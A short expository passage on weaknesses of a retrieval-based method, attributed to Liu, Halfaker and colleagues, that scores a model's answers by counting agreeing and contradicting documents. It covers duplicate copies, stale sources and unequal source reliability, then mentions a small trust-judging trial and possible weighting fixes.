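The method counts every document equally, whether it comes from an authority or a conspiracy website, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge is an important weakness. In one case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. When the researchers showed it the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer, that chewing gum is illegal, because it appeared in several documents.

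Copies distort the score in the same way. If one paper supports a claim and ten copies of one blog post contradict it, the share of contradicting documents is 10/11, or 0.91. Counting the copies as one document lowers it to 0.5. Stale documents also distort the score. If the search returns one document for an old rule and one for the new rule, an answer that correctly follows the new rule scores no better than one that follows the old rule. An answer that mentions both would score higher, even when the user needs only the current rule.

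In a small trial, asking a model to judge each document's trustworthiness before revising its answers raised accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. A stronger fix might be to count documents that share an origin as one source, leave out those that no longer apply, and weight the rest by how often similar sources have been right about similar claims. Setting those weights would require claims that have since been shown to be true or false, and nobody has yet collected enough of them from practitioners' posts.
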